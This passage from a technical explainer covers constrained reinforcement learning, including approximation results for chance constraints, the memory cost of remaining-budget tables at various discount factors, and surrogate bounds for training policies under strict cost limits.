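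McMahan presents this as the first proof that polynomial-time approximation is possible for chance constraints, for deterministic policies with several limits on expected cost, and for combinations of different types of limit. An example of such a combination is a car with an anytime limit on fuel, a limit on expected carbon dioxide emissions and a chance constraint on wear. A designer who can't accept any violation can tighten the limits first, as with the rounded budgets, but the reward guarantee then applies to the tighter limits, and those may be impossible to meet.

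### The size of a remaining-budget table

Lu and Yi's table of failure probabilities shows how much computation tracking the budget can take. Their sample guarantee uses a rounding unit of (1 − γ)/128, or a smaller one if the required reward accuracy is very high. It also requires the table to continue until any later discounted cost is less than one unit. The next table shows the result for a discounted budget of d = 1.

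| Discount factor γ | Time steps | Budget levels | Entries per state, one limit | Entries per state, two limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 95 | 1,281 | 122,000 | 156 million |
| 0.99 | 1,407 | 12,801 | 18 million | 231 billion |
| 0.999 | 18,668 | 128,001 | 2.4 billion | 306 trillion |

At γ = 0.99, the table for a problem with 100 states has 1.8 billion entries, which take about 14 gigabytes at 8 bytes each. With a second limit of the same size, the table needs about 1.8 terabytes for a single state, because it has to cover every combination of the two remaining budgets.

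Coarser rounding makes the table much smaller but the test stricter. In the battery experiment, Lu and Yi used 48 steps and about 200 budget levels, which gives roughly 9,500 table entries per state.

If the state includes the remaining budget, the chance constraint becomes a limit on expected cost, and a linear program can find the best randomized policy as long as the table of states fits in memory. Finding the best deterministic policy is still hard even when the table fits.

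### What this means for trained policies

NP-hardness concerns the hardest instances of a problem. McMahan and Zhu say this kind of analysis may be too pessimistic and suggest studying typical problems instead. In a knapsack with many small items, for example, the linear program splits at most one of them. Dropping that item gives a selection that fits and is worse than the best one by at most the dropped item's value. This loss can be large with three items but is negligible with 1,000 similar ones. So in a deterministic environment, a strict budget is mainly a problem when a few individual costs are large compared with the budget.

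Much of the linear program's advantage is also lost when the policy is a neural network, because training may stop at a locally optimal policy even when the limit is on expected cost.

Researchers who train policies under a chance constraint often replace it with something easier to learn. *Value-at-Risk Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) uses a conservative bound based on the mean and second moment (the average square) of the episode cost, and reports no violations in environments where the limit can be met. Canary, the method by Tangri and Calliess, does much the same. Such a bound still leaves a knapsack problem to solve. In the three-item problem, the cost of a deterministic policy never varies, so its standard deviation is 0 and Canary's condition is that the cost is at most 10.

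The hardness results mean that no fast method is guaranteed to find a policy that meets several strict limits, even when one exists, so a failed training run doesn't show that the limits are impossible to meet. But hardness doesn't explain every failure. Some of Tetteh and Fleming's navigation policies didn't even learn to stand still outside the hazards, which doesn't require solving a hard problem like knapsack.

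Checking a finished policy is usually much easier than finding the best one. If the designer knows which transitions are possible, and the policy depends only on the state and the time step, one backward pass gives the highest total cost that any episode can reach. The pass doesn't need a budget table, however finely the costs vary.
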